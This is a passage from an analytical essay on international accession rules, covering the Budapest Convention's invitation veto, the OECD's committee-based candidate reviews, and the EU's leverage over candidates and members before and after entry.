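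Researchers have proposed larger changes for the European Union. *Unblocking the EU accession process for Ukraine* (2025), from the Ukrainian research group New Europe Center, recommends majority voting for most decisions on enlargement. *A Europe that acts* (2026), from the Berlin institute IEP, would use majority voting only for the intermediate steps and keep unanimity for the start and the final vote. Germany and Slovenia have also proposed dropping unanimity for some steps, but *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* (2025), from the Serbian research centre CEP, finds that members would keep most of their vetoes under that plan. Dropping unanimity for the intermediate steps would spare candidates some delays. But a member that wanted a concession could wait until the final vote to demand it, when the candidate has already made its reforms and has the most to lose.

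## How the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime admits states by invitation

The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, has a published requirement for joining and lets any party veto some applicants. A state that does not belong to the Council and took no part in the negotiations can join only if every party agrees to invite it. The parties also expect it to have a suitable law, at least in draft, before it asks to join. The first eleven states to join were all European. By October 2026 the treaty had 84 parties, almost half of them outside Europe.

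### What the treaty requires

According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), a leaflet for governments considering membership, parties must make certain acts crimes, including breaking into computers, interfering with data or systems, and computer-related fraud. Parties must also give investigators powers to secure electronic evidence. These include intercepting internet traffic in real time, as the independent Russian news outlet Meduza notes in *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. Parties must also help one another with extradition and evidence. The duty to share evidence covers any crime, so police can use it to get a murder suspect's messages. Article 15 requires parties to protect human rights when they use these powers, and a party may refuse a request that it considers political persecution.

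The Council of Europe sought parties to the convention from beyond Europe because evidence of cybercrime is often held elsewhere. A fraudster may live in one country, the victim in another, and the company that holds their messages may be in a third. Even if European governments had aligned their own laws, they might still have been unable to get such evidence quickly. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States took part in the negotiations. In 2006 the United States, home to many of the largest internet companies, became the first party from outside the Council.

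Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* describes how a state without special arrangements ordinarily requests data held abroad. If Indian police want account data from an American platform, their request goes through India's home ministry, diplomatic channels and the US Department of Justice to an American court. Such requests took about ten months on average, according to a 2013 estimate by a US presidential review group, and server logs can disappear within days.

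### From request to membership

Article 37 sets the rule for outsiders, and the Council of Europe's *Accession by States which are not member States* (2022) explains how officials apply it:

1. The candidate prepares a law that meets the treaty's requirements. Its foreign minister then writes to the Council's Secretary General and asks to join.
2. The Council's staff consult all its member states, including any that have not joined the treaty, and the parties that are not members of the Council.
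3. A group of government representatives examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, in which the Council's member governments sit. The committee can issue an invitation only if every party to the treaty consents.
4. The candidate has five years to use the invitation. The committee set this limit in 2013.
5. The candidate completes its domestic procedures and deposits its instrument of accession in Strasbourg. At the same time it names the authorities that will handle extradition and requests for evidence, and a contact point that other parties can reach day and night. It must also state any reservations, because it cannot add them later.
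6. The treaty binds the new party from the first day of the month after three months have passed.

Under Article 37, the parties may refuse a state even if its laws fully meet the treaty's requirements, although the leaflet describes the treaty as open to any country prepared to implement it. Each state that joins gets the same veto over later candidates that the founders have.

The legal requirement is weaker than it looks, because the parties can invite a state based on a draft law and make no further decision before the state joins. This resembles admitting a state on a promise to change, which Kelley found less reliable than requiring the change before entry. Since 2012, the treaty's committee has assessed how states carry out their duties, but only after they have joined.

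Kazakhstan, which is not a member of the Council, recently completed the process. Its invitation was due to expire in April 2028, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), so the committee must have issued it around April 2023, after an earlier request. The president signed the ratification law on 12 October 2026, according to Lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026), and Kazakhstan acceded in Strasbourg two days later. It named its prosecutor general's office to handle requests for evidence and a department of the interior ministry as its contact point, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. The treaty binds Kazakhstan from 1 February 2027, almost four years after the invitation. Seychelles was faster, acceding in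 September 2026, about fifteen months after its invitation. In both cases, the parties had already agreed, and the candidate spent this time on domestic steps.

### How membership grew

The Council of Europe's *Milestones* lists new parties by period. The table adds the three states that joined after April 2026 and counts all Council members as European.

| Period | New parties | Of these, outside Europe | Total at the end |
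|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2006–2010 | 19 | 1 | 30 |
| 2011–2015 | 17 | 7 | 47 |
| 2016–2021 | 19 | 13 | 66 |
| 2022–April 2026 | 15 | 15 | 81 |
| May–October 2026 | 3 | 3 | 84 |

Thirty-nine of the 84 parties, or 46 percent, are outside Europe. So is every state that has joined since 2022, partly because few European candidates remain. Eight states joined in 2024, four in 2025 and three in the first ten months of 2026. When Kazakhstan joined, the Council of Europe counted eleven other states that had been invited but had not yet joined.

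### What attracted states

A government can base its cybercrime law on the treaty without joining it. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* reports that 164 states had used the treaty as a guide or source for their own legislation by December 2025. The treaty had 81 parties at the time, so at least 83 of those states had not joined. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* summarises a Council survey that applied a stricter test and found 134 states whose criminal law largely matches the treaty's standards. At least 53 of them were not parties.

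These states' matching laws help the parties, because offenders have fewer places where hacking is legal. But the laws do not oblige any other government to answer these states' requests for evidence. Cooperation on such requests is the main club benefit, and it became more valuable as more states that hold data joined. When Papua New Guinea acceded in May 2026, its government described the treaty in *Papua New Guinea Accedes to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) as the main global framework for cooperation on cybercrime and electronic evidence. According to the Council's leaflet, private companies also seem more likely to cooperate with the authorities of parties, but the leaflet gives no figures and is meant to recruit members.

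States do not have to join the convention to receive training, but those that ask to join may get priority. The Council of Europe has run a programme office in Bucharest since 2014 and has worked with more than 186 countries, far more than have joined. According to a Council of Europe record, the treaty's committee credits the office with much of the progress that parties and observers have made in their laws and institutions, though this is the Council's judgement of its own programme. Under strict entry rules, a poor state may be willing to meet the conditions but lack the lawyers to draft the law or the police to enforce it. Offering help before membership addresses this common problem.

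Parties also get a seat on the committee, which interprets the treaty and prepares additions to it. The committee's guidance notes explain how the 2001 text applies to later problems such as ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 the committee approved the Second Additional Protocol, an optional treaty that lets investigators in one party request some kinds of customer data directly from companies in another.

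### The objections

Russia could have signed without an invitation because it belonged to the Council of Europe during the negotiations and took part in them. It never signed, because its representatives concluded that one article infringed Russia's sovereignty. Meduza reports that Alexander Seger, a former executive secretary of the treaty's committee, has maintained that they misread the article.

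India objected to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. Hindustan Times, drawing on a paper co-written by the cybersecurity researcher Sandeep Shukla, reports that India refused to join for two decades because foreign authorities could have reached data on Indian servers without Indian authorisation. The consent requirement partly answers this objection, since the article gives foreign police no right to break into a server, but the government of the country where the data is stored still has no say.

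Brazil objected that it had no part in drafting the convention. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on digital diplomacy, Brazil argued that the treaty favoured the West and was not inclusive. The Council of Europe replies that any new party can help negotiate later instruments. Latecomers therefore have a say in protocols and guidance, but they must accept the original text as it stands. This may have been enough for Brazil, which began the accession process in December 2019, after an invitation, and has since joined.

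### The rival treaty

Russia drew up a replacement for the Budapest Convention. According to Meduza, it presented a draft to a forum of security chiefs in St Petersburg in 2016 and a text to the United Nations in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that started negotiations on a new treaty. India voted for the resolution and Brazil abstained. EU Cyber Direct notes that China, which had stayed outside the Budapest Convention, had consistently supported Russia's efforts.

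The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after almost five years of talks involving more than 150 countries. When it opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, 71 states signed it. States can join without the approval of existing parties. The UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité* says the convention is open to all states and will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

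Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) reported on 6 November 2026 that the UN cybercrime convention had 95 signatures and three ratifications. The signatories include the European Union and India, which signed on 25 September. ABC Color's *Asamblea Nacional de Nicaragua aprueba la Convención de la ONU* (2026) reported in December that Nicaragua's parliament had also approved the treaty, but Nicaragua's ratification will count only when the government deposits it. The United States did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that it was still reviewing the text.

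Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam are the only states that have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, and all three limited what they accepted. Qatar excluded three articles, including those on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent. Azerbaijan will treat some of the listed acts as crimes only when they cause serious harm. Vietnam declared that none of the treaty's provisions apply directly in its law, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. The Budapest Convention also allows reservations on points that it lists. New Zealand, for example, declined to make warrants for intercepting traffic data available for less serious offences. Qatar's reservation goes much further because it excludes whole crimes.

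Opening the negotiations to everyone changed the substance less than Russia had hoped. Russia wanted to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final text deals mainly with offences such as hacking and fraud. Russia, China and Iran also failed to weaken its human-rights safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. Like the Budapest Convention, the final text requires parties to run 24-hour contact points and preserve evidence on request.

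The larger difference is who can send requests. The UN treaty provides for sharing evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one that carries at least four years in prison. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objects in *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills* that many governments punish speech that severely and could get foreign help to pursue their critics. The Budapest Convention's scope is also wide, covering evidence of any crime, but its parties can keep out a government they expect to misuse the system. Under the UN treaty, they would have to accept that government as a partner and rely on the grounds for refusing individual requests.

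### What the invitation rule achieved and cost

The Budapest Convention grew from 11 parties to 84 without weakening its original duties. The veto over candidates is probably only part of the reason, because newcomers had to accept a finished text and could not lower its requirements by joining. The veto more clearly helps by giving candidates a reason to prepare a law before they apply. Its value as a filter is harder to judge, because membership figures don't include the states it kept out or deterred.

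Control over who joins has also not led the existing members to deepen their cooperation quickly. The Second Additional Protocol opened for signature in May 2022. By June 2026 only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, while 48 other parties had signed without ratifying and 30 had not signed. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that had only signed, so reluctance among states that joined later cannot be the main explanation. Because the protocol is optional, the willing parties could at least go ahead without the others ratifying it.

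Of the states that have signed the UN treaty, 44 are also parties to the Budapest Convention and 50 are not, according to a comparison of the Council of Europe's membership list with the Dutch Treaty Database's record of signatures. Many governments evidently see no need to choose between the two treaties. Kazakhstan, for example, signed the UN treaty in Hanoi and joined the Budapest Convention a year later. But the 50 states outside the Budapest Convention include China, India, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The Budapest parties could use these states' cooperation, especially because Chinese criminal syndicates run many of the scam compounds in Southeast Asia that target Indian victims.

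The invitation rule is not to blame for all of this. Russia did not need an invitation, and India objected to the text. Letting any state accede would have removed the veto, but it would not have changed Article 32(b) or given India a part in the drafting. India did take part in drafting at the United Nations, where its submissions helped shape the language on sovereignty over data transfers. The founders of the Budapest Convention might have kept some of these states by reopening the disputed article, but they would have risked losing a provision that existing parties wanted.

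They now have to defend their approach in a second forum. Governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol to the UN treaty (Anjum and Abdalla, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, 2026). Russia has proposed adding many offences, including extremism and offences involving historical content, and China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information with AI. The European Union, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have urged restraint. In January 2026, the states negotiating the rules for the treaty's future conference also failed to agree on how far civil-society groups may take part.

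The UN treaty is not yet much of a substitute for membership in the Budapest Convention. It needs 37 more ratifications to enter into force, and unless the United States joins, it will give India little new help in obtaining data that American companies hold.

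## How the OECD reviews a candidate

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 members, votes on whether to invite a candidate only after examining it, whereas the parties to the Budapest Convention can invite a state that has only a draft law. OECD committees compare the candidate's laws and practice with OECD standards and tell the candidate what to change before they approve. Governments spend years on reforms to join, even though the OECD offers members no special access to one another's markets and gives most of its research and advice to non-members as well.

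### The decision to open talks

The OECD's Council, in which every member has a seat, first makes a political decision on whether to open talks with a state. In 2004 a working group led by the Japanese ambassador Seiichiro Noboru proposed four criteria for this decision: like-mindedness, being a "significant player", mutual benefit and global considerations, such as the balance between European and other members.

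*More than Just a Rich Country Club* (Davis 2016) describes how members disagreed over the four criteria. European governments that wanted to bring in more EU states favoured an explicit test of democracy and a market economy. Japan, Canada and Australia stressed size because they hoped to attract large emerging economies. The United States wanted to keep the organisation small but also to admit Israel. Noboru told Davis he was dismayed that the Council never turned the criteria into firm conditions. The Council cited the same four criteria when it opened talks with Indonesia in February 2024.

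A state can wait longer for the Council to open talks than for the review itself. Romania applied in April 2004, according to Calea Europeană's *Oana Țoiu*. The Council opened talks with it in January 2022, together with Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia and Peru. The OECD would give each country a roadmap only after the country confirmed that it shared the members' stated values (OECD 2022).

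### What the committees examine

A roadmap sets out the terms of the review, the committees that will carry it out and the principles that each will apply. Indonesia's roadmap (OECD, 2024) lists 26 committees, on subjects from taxation and bribery to fisheries and shipbuilding. Indonesia must first submit an initial memorandum comparing its laws, policies and practices with every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members. These instruments include binding decisions and non-binding recommendations, such as the OECD's principles on AI. Where Indonesia falls short, it must propose changes and a schedule for making them.

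The OECD's staff then gather more information and write background reports for the committees. A committee may question the candidate in several rounds, and it also meets without the candidate. Its chair can send the candidate a letter listing problems and recommendations. Each committee decides which reforms the candidate must adopt before it will finish its review.

Reviewers examine how a candidate applies its laws as well as what the laws say. The anti-bribery group checks whether the candidate has made it a crime to bribe foreign officials and whether companies are liable for such bribes. It also examines whether investigators, prosecutors and judges are free of undue influence and have the capacity to pursue cases. The environment committee wants evidence that the candidate is carrying out measures against deforestation.

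A candidate must accept the OECD's rules on its own budget, staff and governance without exception. It can make reservations to other instruments, but only in line with what existing members do. Under the investment codes, a reservation can cover existing restrictions but not new ones. To join, Indonesia must free long-term capital movements, such as share purchases, but it needs only a timetable for abolishing its remaining controls on short-term movements.

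When a committee is satisfied, it adopts a formal opinion. The Council receives all the opinions as one package, so a single unfinished review holds up the whole application. The candidate also submits a final statement accepting the obligations of membership and recording any agreed reservations. The Council then decides unanimously whether to invite the candidate. Besides the committees' opinions, it may consider the candidate's values and its conduct in other international bodies. If invited, the candidate signs and ratifies an accession agreement. It becomes a member on the day it deposits its instrument of accession with the French government.

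### Completed reviews

The Council opened talks with two of the four newest members on one day and with the other two on another, according to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*.

| State | Talks opened | Roadmap adopted | Joined | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | May 2013 | October 2013 | July 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Colombia | May 2013 | September 2013 | April 2020 | 6 years 11 months |
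| Lithuania | April 2015 | July 2015 | July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | July 2015 | May 2021 | 6 years 1 month |

The two Latin American states took about twice as long as the two Baltic ones. The OECD sets no deadline and says the pace depends on how quickly a candidate supplies information and acts on recommendations. Latvia and Lithuania had already changed many of their laws to enter the European Union, which probably made their reviews faster.

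Colombia still had to report to committees after it joined. The OECD published summaries of Colombia's progress for 2021, 2022 and 2023, and separate reports from the committee on employment and labour for the same years. It lists no separate committee reports for the other three states, which suggests that labour policy was still a particular concern when members let Colombia in.

Davis reports that Japan, which joined in 1964, was reluctant to open its shipping industry to foreign competition because it considered the industry to be in crisis. Members insisted, and when the government saw that refusing would delay its entry, it agreed to phase out its limits on the use of foreign ships. But it kept its restrictions on foreign direct investment in manufacturing by making a reservation.

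Mexico joined in 1994. It opened its shipping services, passed a law that admitted investors from all countries, and let foreign companies issue shares on its stock market. Members worried that investors had no adequate way to settle disputes, so the government added a dispute-settlement mechanism to the investment law. Mexico used reservations to keep limits on some financial and transport services and on foreigners' transactions in pesos. The government was already liberalising the economy and had just negotiated a free-trade agreement with the United States and Canada, so it might have made some of these changes anyway. However, the investment law went further than the free-trade agreement required.

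### Where the current candidates stand

Eight states were candidates in June 2026, according to Radio Romania International. Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru and Romania received their roadmaps in June 2022, and Argentina and Indonesia received theirs in March 2024. Thailand received its roadmap in July 2024 and has to satisfy 26 committees, according to Orbitax's *OECD Launches Accession Process for Thailand*.

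Romania is the furthest along, according to its government. By March 2026, 23 of the 25 OECD committees reviewing it had given formal opinions, and only the trade and investment committees had not. That month, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said he intended to send the invitation in June, according to AGERPRES's *OECD's Cormann plans to extend invitation for Romania to join OECD* (2026). By June, the investment review was complete, but the trade review was not.

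At the end of August, Romania still had 24 opinions, and the foreign minister said the technical work for the last one was finished (Gândul, *România este tot mai aproape de aderarea la OCDE*, 2026). On 10 October, Prime Minister-designate Luca Niculescu said "one small detail" remained to be settled (AGERPRES, *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD*, 2026). In early November, after a call with Cormann, he still described membership as a goal (ACTMedia, *PM Niculescu*, 2026).

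The committees discuss candidates in confidence, so outsiders may not learn what the detail is or which members care about it. Bulgaria may be next. In BTA's *Foreign Minister Petrova Meets OECD Secretary-General Cormann in Paris*, Cormann describes it as well placed to finish the technical phase in 2026.

### Political alignment and economic standards

Members can stop a review for reasons unrelated to the committees' work. Russia applied in 1996, and the Council opened talks in 2007. In 2011 an OECD report identified the state's role in the economy, the weak rule of law, and restrictive trade and investment policies as problems, but the talks continued. The Council postponed them after Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, and ended them after a meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion.

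A single member can also keep a state out over a bilateral dispute. Cyprus made the demanding reforms needed to join the European Union but has never joined the OECD. Davis attributes this partly to Turkey's objections. Under Indonesia's roadmap, bilateral issues should not obstruct accession, but any member can still veto the invitation.

Davis tested whether politics or economics better explains admission in general, using the same kind of model as she and Wilf used for GATT, with data on 150 countries from 1961 to 2011. Allies of the United States joined at about 2.3 times the rate of otherwise similar countries. Income mattered even more, as her estimate implies that a country with twice the income per person of an otherwise similar one joined at nearly four times the rate. The share of trade in a country's economy had no clear effect, although the OECD promotes open trade. Countries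 that had promised the International Monetary Fund (IMF) not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions joined at about twice the rate of others, but this result was not statistically secure.

Most of the countries that joined in this period were founders, which faced no accession review. When Davis looked only at the fifteen that joined after 1961, the evidence for alignment was weaker. The estimated effect of an American alliance was larger but no longer significant at the usual level, and voting with the United States at the United Nations had no significant effect. The promise to the IMF now had a large and significant effect. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate the size of these effects reliably, but the results do not support the view that economic policy was irrelevant to later admissions.

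Davis concludes that wealth, democracy and alignment could partly make up for one another. Turkey was poor when it became a founding member, but it belonged to NATO. Switzerland was rich and belonged to no alliance. As with GATT, part of the pattern of membership probably reflects which states want to join. India, for example, has said it does not want to join, and Brazil kept its distance for years before it became a candidate.

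The model also does not separate the Council's decisions from the committees' reviews. Politics could determine which states get a review, and the committees could then hold all of those states to much the same standards. The data can't be used to test this, because only four of the states covered (Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia) joined under the roadmaps that the Council has used since 2007.

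### Reform before entry

The main strength of the OECD's procedure is that specialists examine each subject and members withhold the invitation until the candidate has made the changes the members consider essential. The roadmap is also public, which helps a government defend its reforms at home. Davis argues that members have good reason to be demanding before they admit a candidate, because the OECD has no formal sanctions, so a member that breaks its rules risks little more than criticism.

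In her view, candidates put up with this mainly for the status of belonging to a group of rich democracies and for a seat in the meetings where officials compare policies. They also hope to attract investors. Romania's foreign minister has cited a central-bank estimate that joining would add 0.8 to 1 percent to the country's output.

This kind of status loses value if too many states have it, so members have an interest in keeping standards high. The prospect of gaining it may also be less persuasive when a reform threatens something a government considers vital. Japan, for example, gave way on shipping but not on foreign investment in its factories.

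Members of the OECD seem to cooperate more than its weak enforcement would suggest. Davis cites a 2005 study in which Andrew Rose found that OECD membership was associated with over 50 percent more trade between two countries, a stronger association than he found for the GATT and the World Trade Organization. But states have often begun opening their economies before they join, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra trade is due to membership.

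The review is a lot of work for a small administration. Indonesia must appoint a senior coordinator at home, post an official to Paris and name a contact for every committee. It must also supply its documents in English or French and pay for the review in advance, including OECD staff time. The requirements can grow during the review, because the Council may change the roadmap and the candidate must assess itself against any new instruments. OECD Watch's *New civil society guide on influencing the OECD accession process* calls the process "opaque and technical" but encourages campaigners to use it to press for reforms at home.

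Admitting a country quickly also carries risks. Davis considers the entry of Mexico and South Korea a warning, because the banking reforms and inflows of foreign capital that came with membership contributed to the financial crises that followed. International banking rules at the time treated loans to the governments of OECD members as risk-free, which made it cheaper for both countries to borrow. Regulators changed those rules in 2004.

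Candidates can also pass laws without enforcing them. The committees are supposed to look at practice, but a law adopted near the end of a review has had little time to show results. A committee can therefore ask for progress reports after entry. Indonesia would have to pay for the evaluation of these reports and let the OECD publish annual summaries. The reports can embarrass a government, but once a country has joined, members can no longer pressure it by withholding an invitation.

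The OECD also does not retest its existing members. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships when they helped found it, and members did not expel Greece or Turkey when democracy broke down there. *OECD membership and the values of the Organisation*, by the OECD's trade union advisory committee (TUAC), applies a stricter version of the entry criteria to various countries. It reports that some current members would do badly under that version, and that some do badly even under the existing criteria. These governments still vote on whether a candidate is fit to join.

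## The European Union's leverage before and after entry

Members of the European Union, like those of the OECD, lose their strongest means of pressure on a candidate when it joins. The loss matters more in the Union because membership brings access to a single market, large transfers of money, the right to work in other member states and a vote on common laws. Candidates make deep reforms to get these benefits. Once inside, a state can undo some of those reforms and block decisions that the other members want.

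### The bargain

At a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993, the Union's leaders agreed that the former communist states of central and eastern Europe could join if they met three conditions. A candidate must have stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It must have a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union. And it must be able to take on the obligations of membership, which include the Union's entire body of law, or *acquis*. *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations* (Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin) puts the acquis at 170,000 pages. The leaders added that the Union itself must be able to absorb new members, which no candidate can bring about on its own.

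Officials divide the acquis into chapters, such as food safety or public procurement, and a candidate now has 33 to negotiate. It can negotiate when it will start applying a rule, but seldom the rule itself. The European Commission, the Union's executive, reports on the candidate's progress. Every member government must agree to open and close each chapter, and every member must ratify the accession treaty.

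### When conditions change a candidate's behaviour

Political scientists call this kind of bargain conditionality, because the members make a benefit depend on reforms. *Governance by Conditionality* (Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, 2004) gives the standard account of when it works. A government adopts the Union's rules if the reward outweighs the political damage at home. The members therefore need to make clear demands and offer a large reward that is not too distant. The candidate must believe that it will be admitted if, and only if, it complies. The reforms must also be tolerable to the people in power and to anyone else who can block them.

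An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose membership is worth 10 points to a government, which expects a 90 percent chance of entry if it reforms and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Reform raises its chance by 80 percentage points, which is worth 8 points, so the government will accept any reform whose drawbacks it puts at less than 8 points. If it comes to expect a 70 percent chance of entry without reform, reform is worth only 2 points. If it thinks the members will never admit it, reform is worth nothing.

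Eight former communist states joined the European Union in May 2004, along with Cyprus and Malta, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in January 2007. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that the former communist states adopted Union law selectively in the early 1990s, then across almost every field once the Union tied adoption to a credible prospect of membership. They adopted even burdensome rules, because a government that refused one risked delaying its country's entry. This change within the same countries is fairly good evidence that the prospect of membership mattered, though their governments were also rebuilding their economies and might have adopted many of the rules anyway.

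The record on democracy is more mixed. In December 1997 the Union left Slovakia out of the first group of countries to start talks because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar treated the opposition and state institutions. Mečiar did not change course, since that would have endangered his hold on power. His opponents formed a government after the 1998 election, talks began in 2000, and Slovakia caught up with its neighbours in time to join in 2004. Latvia eased its citizenship rules for Russian speakers in 1998 under pressure from the Union. Kelley studied policy toward minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania and found that persuasion alone rarely worked against strong domestic opposition, while the offer of membership often did.

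The reward for joining was large. According to the European Parliament (2025), income per person in the states that joined in 2004 has grown by 30 percent on average. The Parliament also credits membership with 12 percent more economic growth, though that figure depends on a projection of how these states would have grown outside the Union.

### Why leverage falls on the day of entry

In the invented example, a state that has joined keeps its 10 points whether or not it complies. The other members can threaten only smaller losses, such as a fine or a cut in funding. If they threaten a loss of 3 points and have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to impose it, the state's expected loss is 0.6 points, and it will refuse any reform that would lose it more than that. Gray and colleagues cite Milada Vachudova, who makes the same general point about the Union's leverage over full members.

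The unanimity rule makes a candidate satisfy the strictest member, but it also protects a state once it has joined. Article 7 of the Union's treaty lets members suspend a state's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the Union's values, but only after every other government agrees that the breach exists, so a single ally can block the suspension. The accused state can also trade its own votes for leniency.

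Lost leverage may not fully explain what went wrong in some new members. The political scientists Anghel and Jones argue in *The key question for the EU is not whether to enlarge* that there was ample evidence of failing democracy in Hungary before it joined, and that the Union's criteria had little to do with the forces undermining democracy there. Gray and colleagues add that candidates can misrepresent their positions while applying. Existing members need better tests before entry if they chose badly, but only a remedy after entry will help if they chose well and a later government changed direction.

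### Bulgaria and Romania

The EU's members signed accession treaties with Bulgaria and Romania in 2005, with entry planned for January 2007. The treaties let the members postpone entry, but as a rule only if they all agreed, according to DCNews' *O perioadă de probă de 15 ani pentru viitorii membri ai UE*. Both states could therefore be fairly sure of getting in, although neither had finished reforming its courts or bringing corruption under control.

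The Commission responded in December 2006 with the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, under which it would keep reporting on these reforms after entry. It set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria. The accession treaties also contained safeguard clauses that would have let other members refuse to recognise the two countries' court decisions. The Commission never used these clauses, which expired after three years, and from 2010 the mechanism relied mainly on publicity.

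The mechanism still had some effect. In 2012 Romania's government tried to remove the president and weaken the Constitutional Court, but retreated on several points under pressure from the Commission. Cutting aid addressed a narrower problem. In 2008 Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million in aid because of fraud and poor management, under ordinary spending rules separate from the mechanism.

The Netherlands and some other members also gained leverage from the Schengen area, where states do not normally check passports at their shared borders. They kept Bulgaria and Romania out of it, citing the unfinished reforms. Austria later blocked the two countries over migration, which weakened any promise that reform would get them in. The Commission closed the mechanism in September 2023, almost 17 years after Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU, and Schengen states ended land border checks with them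 in January 2025.

### Poland and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party took office in 2015, eleven years after the country joined the EU, and gave politicians more control over the courts. The Commission began the Article 7 procedure against Poland in December 2017. Hungary promised to veto any sanction, and the members never voted on one.

The Union's Court of Justice had more success because it could act without the governments' consent. Poland reversed a law that forced Supreme Court judges to retire early after the Court intervened in 2018. In 2021 the Court fined Poland €1 million a day over a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland abolished the chamber the next year, but critics considered its replacement little better. The fines had reached roughly €550 million by June 2023.

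The Commission also withheld money from Poland. In February 2024, two months after Donald Tusk's government took office, the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, and in May it ended the Article 7 procedure. The new government had presented a plan and taken first steps, but the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could still veto the laws it needed. Poland was therefore rewarded before it had finished its reforms, like the states that the Council of Europe admitted on a promise.

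Hungary tested the same instruments for longer. Viktor Orbán returned to office in 2010, six years after Hungary joined the EU, and used a two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and reshape the courts. The European Parliament started the Article 7 procedure against Hungary in September 2018. This time Poland offered to protect Hungary, and the case never reached a vote on sanctions while Orbán was in power.

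In December 2020 the Union adopted a regulation that lets it withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget. The Council of the EU, where the members' ministers vote, decides by qualified majority, so a single government can't block a decision to protect an ally. The regulation does not cover attacks on democracy that have no clear link to the budget. Two years later, when Orbán had been in office for more than twelve years, the Council suspended 55 percent of the money in three programmes for Hungary's poorer regions, about €6.3 billion, because of corruption and irregular public contracts.

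Orbán could still bargain with the Commission. In December 2023 it released €10.2 billion that it had withheld separately over concerns about the independence of Hungarian judges. It did so the day before EU leaders met to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine, a step Orbán had threatened to block. The Commission maintained that Hungary had made the required judicial reforms, but the European Parliament challenged the decision in court.

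Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026 after campaigning to recover the frozen money. In May the Commission offered his government €16.4 billion, including €10 billion from the Union's pandemic recovery fund, according to cash.ch's *EU-Kommission will 4,2 Milliarden Euro für Ungarn freigeben*. Hungary had to meet 27 main targets and more than 100 others. It tightened controls on contracts, gave its anti-corruption authority more powers and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the Union's budget.

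Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reported that the Council ended the 2022 measures on 13 October, releasing €4.2 billion and restoring full access to the Union's student-exchange and research programmes. About €2 billion of the original sum had expired because Hungary had not met the conditions in time. When the Commission proposed the release in September, it was still assessing the €10 billion request, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*. Another €2 billion in regional funding remained blocked over asylum, a child-protection law and academic freedom. Hungary had promised to deal with these issues by the end of the year.

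After a European Parliament mission to Budapest, Green member Freund said that Hungary's reforms largely met the Commission's conditions. He added that it remained to be seen whether the new laws would work in practice (Freund 2026, *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden*).

In both countries, as in Slovakia, the decisive reforms came after voters replaced the government. The frozen money gave Magyar a campaign argument and a reason to reform quickly afterwards. It did not make Orbán give up the arrangements that kept him in power, and nobody can say how many votes it changed.

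### Why ordinary law held up

Despite this sharp fall in leverage, almost all the new members from central and eastern Europe had better records on the rest of the acquis than almost all the older members in the four years after the 2004 enlargement. *After Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2008) compared their records using the Commission's legal cases against members.

These figures count only the breaches that the Commission noticed and pursued. *Three Worlds of Compliance or Four?* (2008), by Gerda Falkner and Oliver Treib, examines how four new members, Czechia, Hungary, Slovakia and Slovenia, applied labour and equality rules. Their parliaments had generally written the rules into national law, but inspectors and courts often failed to enforce them. Falkner and Treib found the same weakness in some older members.

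A country can comply well with ordinary Union law while its democracy deteriorates, because the incentives differ. A rule on food labelling is precise, and a government gives up little by following it. Officials who learned to apply Union law before entry go on doing so, and the Commission can take the state to court without other governments' approval. But independent judges and a free press can cause a ruling party to lose power. The standards that protect them are also vaguer, and the heaviest sanction for violating those standards requires unanimity among the other governments. So the conditions that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier identified still hold for much of the acquis after entry, but not for the rules that restrain a government determined to stay in office.

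### Repairs before entry

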